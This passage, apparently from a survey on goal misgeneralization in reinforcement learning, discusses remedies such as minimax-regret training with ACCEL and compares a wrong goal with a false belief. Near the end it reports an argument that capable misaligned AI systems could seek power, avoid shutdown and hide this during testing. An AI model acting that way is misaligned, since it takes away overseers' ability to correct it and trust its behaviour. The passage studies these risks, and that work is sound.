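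However, a repair does not always correspond to a single diagnosis. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Correcting false estimates looks like a repair to the agent's beliefs, but the paper argues that it reduces both kinds of failure, because the agent uses its understanding of its own abilities to judge targets, and better judgement makes it less likely to favour a bad one.

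More varied experience can also fix a failure that nobody has fully diagnosed. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a grid world in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters attack, and can pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. It may have come to pursue shields for their own sake, or it may have acted as if monsters were still around. Longer training episodes solved the problem whichever explanation is right, since an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

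### Training on the levels with the most regret

Designers often don't know which proxy an agent will learn, so they can't simply add the levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for those levels by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in levels where the proxy and the true goal agree, and at most 1 in levels where they differ. If they differ in a share $\alpha$ of training levels, the policy's average loss is at most $\alpha$. So whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can stop at this policy, even if it does badly in the test.

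Minimax-regret training instead minimizes the agent's worst-case regret. When the policy can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of the available levels, including the test mixture. This is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main theoretical result, and it assumes that the experimenters can train on the revealing levels and that the reward there is correct.

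An algorithm called an adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them more often. The simpler adversary stores these levels, and the more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits them to make similar ones. In the maze where cheese usually lies in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, about a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret calculations succeeded at every positive share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000, in all three environments.

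Regret can seldom be calculated exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible return. A practical estimate replaces the best possible return with the highest return seen so far in each level. In the environment with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training, probably because agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in the levels that mattered. If no training level distinguishes the proxy from the goal, an adversary that only replays levels can't provide one that does. ACCEL can still succeed, but only if its edits can create such levels.

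These agents received grids of ones and zeros, so the experiments do not show whether the method fixes failures caused by colour or rendering. For agents with incomplete information, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no policy can avoid. If the image hides the goal object in some levels, even the best policy will have high regret there. An adversary might then fill training with levels where the object is invisible, and those can't teach an agent to recognize it.

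### Which failure is more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence. The obvious reply is that an agent acting skilfully on a misperception can also do serious harm.

The medical example shows how serious such a failure can be. Suppose the first treatment works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%, but in the AI's internal model the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI has the right goal and reasons correctly from its model, yet it picks the first treatment every time. As a result, 60 fewer patients in every 100 get well than would with the second. This error affects everyone the AI treats, whereas an ordinary accident might affect one patient, and nothing in the AI's conduct looks incompetent.

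In a highly capable system, a wrong goal still seems worse than a false belief. The misinformed AI would switch treatments if it learned the true figures, and it would have no reason to hide its mistake from its doctors. Ngo and colleagues argue that capable systems with misaligned goals could seek power, avoid shutdown and conceal this behaviour during testing. Learning more would help such a system pursue its goal without making it more likely to abandon that goal.

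The CoinRun agent, the mouse, and an agent whose only "goal" is a habit of moving right can't do any of this. For such systems, the cause of the failure matters mainly for choosing a repair. The harm it does depends more on what the agent controls and how long it runs before someone notices.
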